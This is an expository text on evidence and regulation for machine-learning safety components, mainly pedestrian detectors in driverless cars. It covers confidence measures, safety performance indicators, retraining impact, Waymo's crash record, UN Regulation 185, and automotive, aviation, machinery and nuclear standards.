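*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a closely related one, and one used weighted averages. Only two included any empirical assessment, and most of the others offered a worked example that gave a plausible answer.

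Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the worked examples where they could. They then looked for variants that gave implausible answers, keeping the original rules and weights as far as possible to avoid the charge that they had misused the method. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve methods. Bloomfield and Rushby later overstated this result by writing that all twelve had failed. A counterexample does not prove that a method is worse than unaided judgement, but Graydon and Holloway argue that its supporters now need controlled experiments or historical studies, because another worked example would not settle the question.

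Average confidence can be misleading. In a hypothetical safety argument covering ten equally weighted hazards, the assessor is 99 percent confident that the car controls each of nine hazards but has no confidence that it controls the tenth. The average is 89 percent, which is high enough to obscure the lack of confidence about the tenth.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the older methods combined judging whether an argument is sound with measuring how strongly to believe it. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers judge soundness first. The tenth hazard would fail at that stage, so nobody would calculate an average. Bloomfield and Rushby report that their 2025 method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

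The reply works for a missing branch but less well for a weak one. If confidence in the tenth hazard were 60 percent, the average would be 95 percent, and only the reviewers' own threshold for acceptable evidence could keep the case from being accepted. It is therefore sensible to limit how the number is used. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the tools for Assurance 2.0, rules out using it for overall decisions and recommends it for finding weak parts of an argument and comparing alternatives. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view from experience, finding that credible numbers were hard to obtain but that trying to produce them improved the safety case.

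### Indicators that test a claim in service

Cars on the road produce evidence that nobody had when the safety case was written. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, introduced the safety performance indicator (SPI) to use this evidence. An SPI attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands. Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as crashes, while leading indicators track earlier signs of trouble, such as a rise in low-confidence classifications.

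For the braking camera, engineers could count the people whom the radar detects at night but the camera misses, with a threshold of 1 miss per 100 people the radar detects. The threshold has to allow for chance, because a camera with a true miss rate of 1 in 100 has a 9 percent probability of missing two or more of the first 50 people. The count also excludes anyone whom both sensors miss.

Herd and Heinemann use SPIs to update confidence while a system runs. Their example is the cone detector, which is part of a function that recognises roadworks on motorways. The monitor examines ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The update then has two steps:

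1. The method adds the ten results to the existing evidence, which reduces uncertainty.
2. If there were violations, it moves part of the belief in the claim directly to disbelief. The share it moves is proportional to the belief that the indicator was violated.

Simple counting would react too slowly, because two bad frames hardly change a record of 2,440 cones. In the second step, however, two violations in ten frames give a disbelief of 2/12 in the indicator, which is enough to move about a sixth of the belief in the claim.

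Herd and Heinemann tried this rule in a driving simulator. In a scene where some cones hid others, belief fell sharply and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night-time run left considerable uncertainty because it contained little evidence. The rule behaved as designed, but the trial did not test whether a belief of, say, 0.8 corresponds to any particular level of danger. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the penalty departs from Bayesian updating. The belief value is best understood as an alarm level, which a fleet operator could use to decide when to slow cars down or call in an engineer.

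Two assumptions would also be hard to satisfy on a real road. The first is that the monitor can detect every miss, which is possible in simulation because the simulator knows where every cone is. The second is that successive windows are independent. Ten frames of a row of cones look much like the next ten, so uncertainty shrinks faster than it should.

### Separate guarantees for separate situations

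A single confidence figure can hide the conditions in which a component fails. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as "rainy, night", and keeps a separate subjective-logic opinion for each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without influencing it. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence by probability. For example, if the estimated probability of rain is 80 percent, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. The method calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

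In a synthetic test with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles, though those for rare situations remained more uncertain. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on 10,000 road photographs from the BDD100K dataset. These are some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
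|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but does not show the problem in fog. Separate figures also let engineers recalculate the overall rate for a place with a different operational profile.

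The detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. Herd and colleagues place this result among situations where performance looks adequate but needs more testing, which is too generous. If the true detection rate in fog were 65 percent, a result this poor would occur in about one in 16,000 samples of 22 independent sightings. The 22 people may come from only a few photographs, which would make the evidence less conclusive, but it still points to a real weakness.

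Dividing the evidence by ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most of them with no data. In this study, a truck on a foggy night appeared only once. The detector missed it, and the method estimated a detection rate of 33 percent, which mainly reflects the starting assumption. Mislabelled situations also distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues moved evidence from clear days into the foggy situation, the method began to overestimate the detector's performance in fog. The method also counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car. It never discounts old observations, so if the component changes, the estimate still reflects how it used to perform.

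### What survives a retraining

Retraining changes a component abruptly and can alter every weight. Much of the safety case does not depend on the weights, however, so engineers need not rebuild all of it. They use change-impact analysis to identify the parts that do. They record what each piece of evidence depends on, such as a version of the network, a dataset or a type of camera. When one of these changes, they mark the evidence that depends on it and follow the argument upwards to every claim that used that evidence.

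For the braking car, the analysis might give the following result.

| Part of the case | After retraining the camera network |
|---|---|
| Tests and robustness proofs for the network | Repeat all of them |
| Monitor thresholds and calibrated confidence scores | Measure them again, because the network's internal values and outputs have changed |
| Tests of the whole car | Repeat those in which the camera can affect braking |
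| Field record | Keep it as evidence about the old version |
| Argument about the training data | Review the new images and check that none are also in the test set |
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Keep them, unless the new images reveal a hazard or extend the ODD |
| Proof about the brake controller | Keep it while the controller and the form of its inputs stay the same |

General methods of reasoning also remain valid after retraining. Bloomfield and Rushby propose keeping them outside the argument as separately reviewed theories with standard templates. The zero-failure formula could be one such theory. Reviewers would not need to re-examine the formula after each retraining, but they would have to check its side-claims, such as the claim that the new test is a random sample.

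The analysis is only as reliable as the record of dependencies. If nobody recorded that a monitor's threshold came from version 6 of the network, nothing will prompt the engineers to measure it again for version 7.

When engineers repeat the tests, they should look at every recording on which the old and new versions disagree, because the totals can match even when the misses differ. Suppose each version misses 7 adults in the same 2,000 recordings. The new version may have corrected five of the old misses and introduced five others, all of them people sitting on a kerb. The engineers can then run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes current traffic before it is allowed to control the brakes. Because the car still follows the old version's decisions, shadow mode cannot show how the new version would handle situations that its own decisions would have created.

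### Waymo's record

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has field evidence that most developers lack. In September 2026 it published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the main result, 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82 percent reduction, this implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 at the human rate. With so many crashes, chance could move the 82 percent by only about three points either way. The choice of human benchmark adds more uncertainty than that.

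Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent study also favours Waymo. IIHS analysed about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). As with the detector in fog, the pooled figure is a poor prediction for any one place, so a safety case for a new city needs evidence from that city.

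The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than the average American driver takes about 294 million miles without a death, so 271 million miles would fall slightly short even if there were no deaths. Demonstrating a tenfold improvement would take about 2.9 billion. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a reduction in serious crashes, which is more relevant to deaths than a figure for all injury crashes but still indirect, because serious and fatal crashes need not fall by the same proportion.

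Waymo's fleet has almost certainly run many versions of its software over the distance it has driven. The 82 percent figure therefore reflects how the company developed and operated its cars over that whole period, rather than any single version. Unless Waymo checks each change as carefully as before, the figure doesn't support the claim that its next version will be safe.

Crash counts barely test some of the other claims in a safety case. Suppose several cars from a driverless fleet enter a freeway construction closure, and one tries to get around the police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, and the company responds by pausing its freeway rides.

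The incident does not change the injury statistics. But a safety case for freeway driving needs a claim that the cars stay out of closed roads and obey the police, and the incident is a rebutting defeater for that claim. It also undercuts any argument that infers safety at closures from the overall crash record, since that record can cover many millions of miles without a closure of this kind. An SPI that counted entries into closed roads would record the failure even if no crash occurred. It also matters that several cars make the same mistake. Cars that share software can share a flaw, so their failures are not independent, whereas the errors of separate human drivers mostly are.

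Pausing freeway rides narrows the ODD, which removes the immediate danger but does not resolve the defeater. To resume, the company would have to find out why the cars entered the closures, correct the fault and test the correction on closures that its engineers did not use to develop it. By the zero-failure formula, 299 varied staged closures without an error would give 95 percent confidence that the cars fail at fewer than 1 in 100 closures. That figure would apply only if the staged closures resembled real ones, including the patrol cars.

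## What regulators and standards ask for

Before a driverless car carries passengers, someone outside the company may have to accept the evidence that it is safe. Who that is and what they accept vary by country and industry. In the EU, India and many other places, an authority must approve each vehicle type before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator looks for problems afterwards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that type approval therefore depends most on test records and inspections from before the sale, while self-certification depends most on reports made after it.

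### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides how much of it to write into its own law.

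Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within the six months allowed by the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. They do not cover driver assistance. The braking camera from earlier sections would therefore fall under them only as part of a car that drives itself. Such a car must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and its manufacturer must provide four kinds of evidence:

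- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer shows how it finds hazards, assigns responsibility, supervises suppliers and controls changes throughout the life of the product.
- **Tests in three settings.** These are simulation, test tracks and public roads, which the drafters call pillars. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulator is credible.
- **A safety case.** It describes the system and its ODD, explains the safety concept, and sets out claims, arguments and evidence.
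- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer reports serious events and periodically reports on the fleet's performance. A recorder in each car stores the relevant data.

The authority audits the management system, assesses the test environments and reviews the safety case. It can also run its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal, listed among the rules' working papers on the website GlobalAutoRegs, covers how to choose these tests. Under the proposal, an assessor could pick scenarios from the claims in the safety case and test inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it. For example, if the safety case claims that the camera misses at most 1 in 100 adults at night, the assessor could put a dummy in a reflective jacket on a dark track.

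According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This leaves a lot to interpretation, including what counts as a competent and careful driver. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they apply this concept and could use different methods, such as comparing the car with a model of a reference driver.

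The choice of model affects which collisions count as acceptable. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h on a dry road when a person steps out 18 metres ahead. A reference driver who reacts in one second needs 19.9 metres to stop and hits the person, while one who reacts in three quarters of a second needs 17.2 metres and stops in time. A manufacturer that chose the slower driver could therefore count a collision in this situation as acceptable.

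### What the UN rules leave open

The guidance that should settle such questions is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 is likely to take effect. The British delegation has also found requirements that lack matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that correspond to no requirement, according to an October 2026 list of papers on GlobalAutoRegs. A second phase of drafting will address such problems, with proposals due by January 2029.

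That phase will also consider end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to decisions. Japan's paper on these systems raises the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. It proposes identifying the issues before discussing special requirements, so manufacturers of such systems will have to build their first safety cases without those requirements.

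Retraining raises a similar problem. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", under which authorities would audit how a company handles data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that model updates would not need a new approval. But an audit of the company's procedures would not show whether a retrained network has become worse at detecting children. The proposal is safe only if the procedures include repeating the tests and somebody checks the results. The auditors may also need help. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, which summarises a proposal for an expert group on the subject, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development.

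Monitoring in service also needs good leading indicators. The European Commission tested two simple ones on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Measured by the better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is useful for spotting trends in a fleet but not for judging single events. If one piece of driving in a million ends in a crash, an indicator that flags only 1 percent of normal driving still raises about 10,000 false alarms per crash.

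National versions of the rules are already diverging. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate had told the UN working party that the national rule would follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions. The United States has so far chosen voluntary guidance. NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and work zones.

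### The car industry's own standards

The UN rules state what a manufacturer must demonstrate, and industry standards describe ways to produce the evidence. Four of these standards matter most for a pedestrian detector.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose camera cable or a bug in the braking software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process has to be. However, a network that runs exactly as built and still misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense.

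ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has not malfunctioned but its intended function is not good enough for the situation. It requires engineers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to search for unknown ones. People in reflective jackets were an unknown hazardous scenario for the braking camera until the second team tested it with the dummies.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It covers a learned component's requirements, data, training and testing, and the argument that the component is safe. It has much in common with AMLAS but fits into the car industry's existing process.

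UL 4600 addresses the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It lists topics that the case must cover and mistakes to look for, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a driving test or a maximum miss rate. It is the closest of the four to the UN approach.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, objects that the UN requirements for safety management largely repeat ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards. It wants authorities to accept compliance with those standards where the subject is the same. This is reasonable for company procedures, since a second audit of the same records would add little, but not for the detector's performance, because a company can follow ISO 26262 perfectly and have no evidence about how many pedestrians its network misses.

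### Aviation's list of objectives

Aircraft makers usually work through objectives that a standard sets, rather than writing a free-form argument for their software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Many of these objectives assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for the weights of a neural network.

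EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks for "learning assurance". Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sets objectives for each stage of development. If a camera warns pilots about ground staff on a taxiway, for example, the applicant must define the conditions in which the camera will operate and derive the data requirements from them. It must then show that the data are correct and representative, document the training, and provide evidence that the network will perform as well on new images as on the test images. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the applicant must verify it again. The number and strictness of the objectives depend on how much authority the AI has and how serious its failure would be.

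The paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). It leaves "advanced automation" (Level 3) for later, along with logic-based AI and hybrid systems, a category in which EASA includes large language models. The taxiway camera would be in scope if it only advised the pilot, but not if it stopped an aircraft with no pilot on board.

The concept paper is not law. In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that would apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. EASA started with the areas of aviation that the Act names and designed the framework to extend to others later. Like the concept paper, the proposal focuses on Levels 1 and 2.

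Applicants also need an industry standard that explains how to meet the objectives. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing one together under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. In early December 2026 it was still a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The supporting information, the example uses and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027. Until formal rules exist, EASA can apply its guidance to one project at a time.

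A fixed list makes gaps easier to see. If an applicant has no evidence that its data are representative, the objective stays open, and the reviewer does not have to notice that a claim is missing from a diagram. A list also helps a regulator treat competing applicants alike. But it covers only what its writers thought of, and completing it does not by itself show that the system is safe. An applicant could document representativeness carefully and still have no images from the night shift. In a free-form case, the applicant chooses the claims and has to explain why they are enough together. This suits an unusual design better, but it gives a careless applicant more ways to leave something out.

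### Factories and nuclear plants

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI components by what they do and by how well engineers understand the technology. An example of such a component would be a pedestrian detector that stops a driverless forklift in a factory.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make decisions automatically | A network stops the truck when it detects a person |
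| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network warns a technician that the brakes are wearing out |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A tool helps to write the braking software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends the truck through crowded areas more often |
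| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network counts pallets on a separate computer |

Of the three technology classes, Class I covers technology that engineers can develop under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the properties they need. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A neural network that detects people might qualify as Class II for a modest safety target if its developers can justify the additional methods. For a very demanding target it belongs in Class III, because neither testing nor proof can currently support the claim. The forklift's designers could then use a conventional laser scanner to stop the vehicle and move the network down to level C or D.

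TR 5469 provides information but no requirements that an assessor could enforce. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in development in 2025.

EU law is stricter about who judges the evidence. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so the manufacturer cannot simply declare that they comply. It is open to argument whether this wording covers a network that its developers trained once and then froze.

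The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, builds on this division. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if EU product law requires an outside assessment of the product. The component's provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028. For cars and aircraft, these requirements take effect mainly through each sector's own rules.

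In the UK nuclear industry, operators write safety cases and the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges them. For computer-based safety systems, the regulator expects two separate lines of support. "Production excellence" means that the developers followed a demanding process and corrected its weaknesses. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks by people outside the development team, such as statistical tests and analysis of the finished code. Suppose a neural network keeps a remote-controlled crane from moving while somebody is beneath it. Good records of the network's training would support the first line, and failure-free tests on new recordings would support the second. Neither would be enough alone. Engineers also have no established way to analyze a trained network as they would analyze finished code.

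### One pedestrian detector under six regimes

The simplest way to regulate a pedestrian detector is with a fixed test. FMVSS 127, a US standard for automatic emergency braking that NHTSA issued in 2024, requires a car to avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in specified situations by day and at night. None of the tests uses a dummy in a reflective jacket, so even the first version of the braking camera could pass them all.

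The table compares this test with the other regimes, adapting the detector's job to each industry.

| Regime and use | Evidence that would help to satisfy it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127, emergency braking | The car avoids the dummy in every specified test | A low miss rate on recordings, if the car hits the dummy |
| UN Regulation 185, driverless car | A safety case that links the miss rate to the safety of the whole car, with credible tests and a plan for monitoring | A perfect score on a few track tests, or an ISO 26262 certificate alone |
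| UL 4600, driverless car | An independently assessed safety case that covers the listed topics | Millions of test miles with no argument about what they represent |
| EASA's learning assurance, taxiway camera | Evidence for each applicable objective, from data to final hardware | Excellent results from a network whose training data nobody documented |
| EU Machinery Regulation, forklift | An outside body's assessment, if the detector counts as self-evolving | The manufacturer's own declaration |
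| UK nuclear regulation, crane | Strong development records and independent checks | Either of these alone |

A test report with 4,603 failure-free encounters would be useful under all six regimes except FMVSS 127. The other five would also require an explanation of where the encounters came from, what happens when the detector fails, and whether the tested version is the one in use.

Under Regulation 185, authorities approve vehicles, so a supplier cannot get separate approval for its detector. British officials have started to consider separate approval for a complete driving system, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car that uses it. They warn that it may be hard to divide the requirements between the system's supplier and the vehicle manufacturer, that information could be withheld, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A detector would be even harder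 to approve separately, because an acceptable miss rate depends on the brakes, the other sensors and the ODD.

### Fixed tests or safety cases

Manufacturers know in advance what a fixed test requires, every company faces the same requirement, and outsiders can repeat the test without seeing confidential documents. IIHS found the problem with reflective clothing this way. US law also favours such tests, because federal vehicle standards must be objective and practicable.

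These tests cover little. If a car passes all 20 runs, the zero-failure formula shows with 95 percent confidence only that it fails in at most about one in seven such encounters. This bound applies only to encounters like those in the test, and developers who know the test can tune their network to it. European regulators had already concluded that automated driving was too complex to assess with tests alone. An EU rule for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, supplements its tests with documents that demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk.

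Manufacturers support safety cases in principle but dislike the UN version. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that nobody can measure the "competent and careful" driver, and that the duty to consider all "reasonably foreseeable" situations would require infinitely many tests. It also objects to the draft's statement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no car can stop instantly. It prefers a standard of no unreasonable risk, with measurable criteria for particular scenarios.

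Some of these objections are sound. The draft did not say how much testing was enough, and two authorities could reach opposite decisions about the same car. But the Alliance also quotes NHTSA's acknowledgement that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards do not yet exist. If regulators had to wait for them, they could not judge automated cars before sale. Unless someone defines "no unreasonable risk" numerically, it is no easier to measure than the standard of a careful driver.

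The Alliance's most serious objection is that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft expects. The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it, and a regulator with too few specialists could easily do the same with thousands of pages about a neural network. The Alliance concludes that the United States should rely on document audits and enforcement when problems appear, rather than require approval before deployment. This would need fewer assessors, but other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

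The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who register vehicles and license drivers in North America, wants manufacturers to submit safety cases for approval before deployment, independent third parties to review them, and the public to see summaries. Manufacturers worry that these documents would reveal trade secrets and that opponents could use them in court. If engineers expect opposing lawyers to read a safety case, they may record fewer defeaters (reasons the argument could be wrong). Some legal protection for honestly recorded doubts might therefore improve safety, provided that it did not also protect companies that ignored them.

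Regulation 185 lets regulators combine the two approaches, since an authority can read the safety case and then choose tests that the manufacturer has not seen. A few such tests can refute a claim, though they cannot establish a low failure rate. If the manufacturer claims in the safety case that the camera misses at most 1 in 100 adults in every kind of clothing, but the camera misses three of ten dummies in reflective jackets, the authority can reject the claim without thousands more runs. The authority can also publish the tests afterwards so that other manufacturers can try them, but it must then devise new ones.
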